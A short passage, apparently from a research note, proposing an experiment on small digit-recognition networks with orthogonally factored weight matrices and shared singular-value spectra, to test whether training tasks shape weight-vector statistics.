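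Starting with the small digit-recognition networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues would take less compute. These networks have five hidden layers of 512 neurons, and each weight matrix has the form UΣVᵀ, where U and V remain orthogonal during 30 passes through the data and Σ holds the singular values. One could give several networks the same heavy-tailed Σ, train them on different tasks with several seeds per task, and compare the D and coefficient of variation of their weight vectors. Since the spectra would be identical, only V could cause a difference. If networks trained on different tasks differed more than networks trained on the same task with different seeds, this would confirm the claim for weight vectors.

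Ordinary models have similar but not identical spectra. A small difference in the largest eigenvalues can change the D of many features even when training arranged them in the same way, so each dictionary needs to be compared with its own randomly mixed version WQ.
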